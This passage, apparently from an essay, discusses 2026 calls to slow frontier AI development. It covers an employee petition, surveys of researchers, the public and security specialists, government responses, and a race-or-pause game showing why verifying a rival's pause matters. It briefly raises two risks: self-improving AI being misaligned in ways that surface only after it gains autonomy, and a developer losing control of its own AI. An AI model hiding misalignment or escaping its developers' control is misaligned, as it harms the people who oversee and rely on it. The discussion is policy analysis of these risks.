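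The signatories want governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but they are not asking anyone to do so yet. They give no date for AGI. They say only that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. According to Fortune (2026), a central concern is that self-improving AI might be misaligned in ways that appear only after people have given it more autonomy.

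Under the decision rule, the request is easier to justify than a pause, because developing ways to verify that a rival has stopped a training run costs far less than stopping one. If the early camp is wrong, most of the loss is the money spent on unused tools. But the tools would take time to develop, so people who expect AGI within two years should again prefer the fastest version.

Like most petitions, the statement is weak evidence of opinion because it doesn't show how many employees chose not to sign. A list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including 267 who were anonymous. The signatories had access to unreleased models, and many would lose money if AI proved less valuable than investors hope. But a slowdown that applied to every company might protect today's leading companies from competition, so signing was not necessarily against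 the signatories' interests.

AI researchers in general also seem to have become more cautious. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In a newer survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Sandle concludes that unease has spread well beyond safety campaigners. But that majority includes both people who want somewhat slower development and people who want it to end, and these groups would support very different laws.

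The public leans the same way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which may explain much of the range.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), an Institute for Security and Technology survey supported by the Future of Life Institute, found that a majority of the national security specialists surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. This doesn't imply a particular timeline, because a respondent could reach that view by expecting powerful AI soon or by tolerating very little risk.

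Some people have gone further than asking for tools. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposed in July delaying superintelligence until 2040. In September, Amodei called for the industry to moderate its pace. The Trump administration refused, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes its reason: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin likewise thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

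A simple game shows what the dispute is about. Two developers each choose whether to race or pause, and the illustrative payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 1 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they paused. If a developer who races alone would probably lose control of its own AI, the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2. Pausing is then the best response to a rival who pauses, but racing is still the best response to one who races. Both developers would want a joint pause if each could be sure the other was keeping to it, which is why verification matters so much.

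Which of these two games applies depends on how dangerous self-improving AI would be to its builder, and experts disagree about this as much as they do about when AGI will arrive. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses the decision to start self-improvement when another party faces the same choice, and argues that people still lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

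*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible. It suggests beginning with a survey of American and Chinese AI experts on which risks they see and which methods of dealing with each are most promising. The answers would probably conflict at first but might reveal unexpected agreement across borders.
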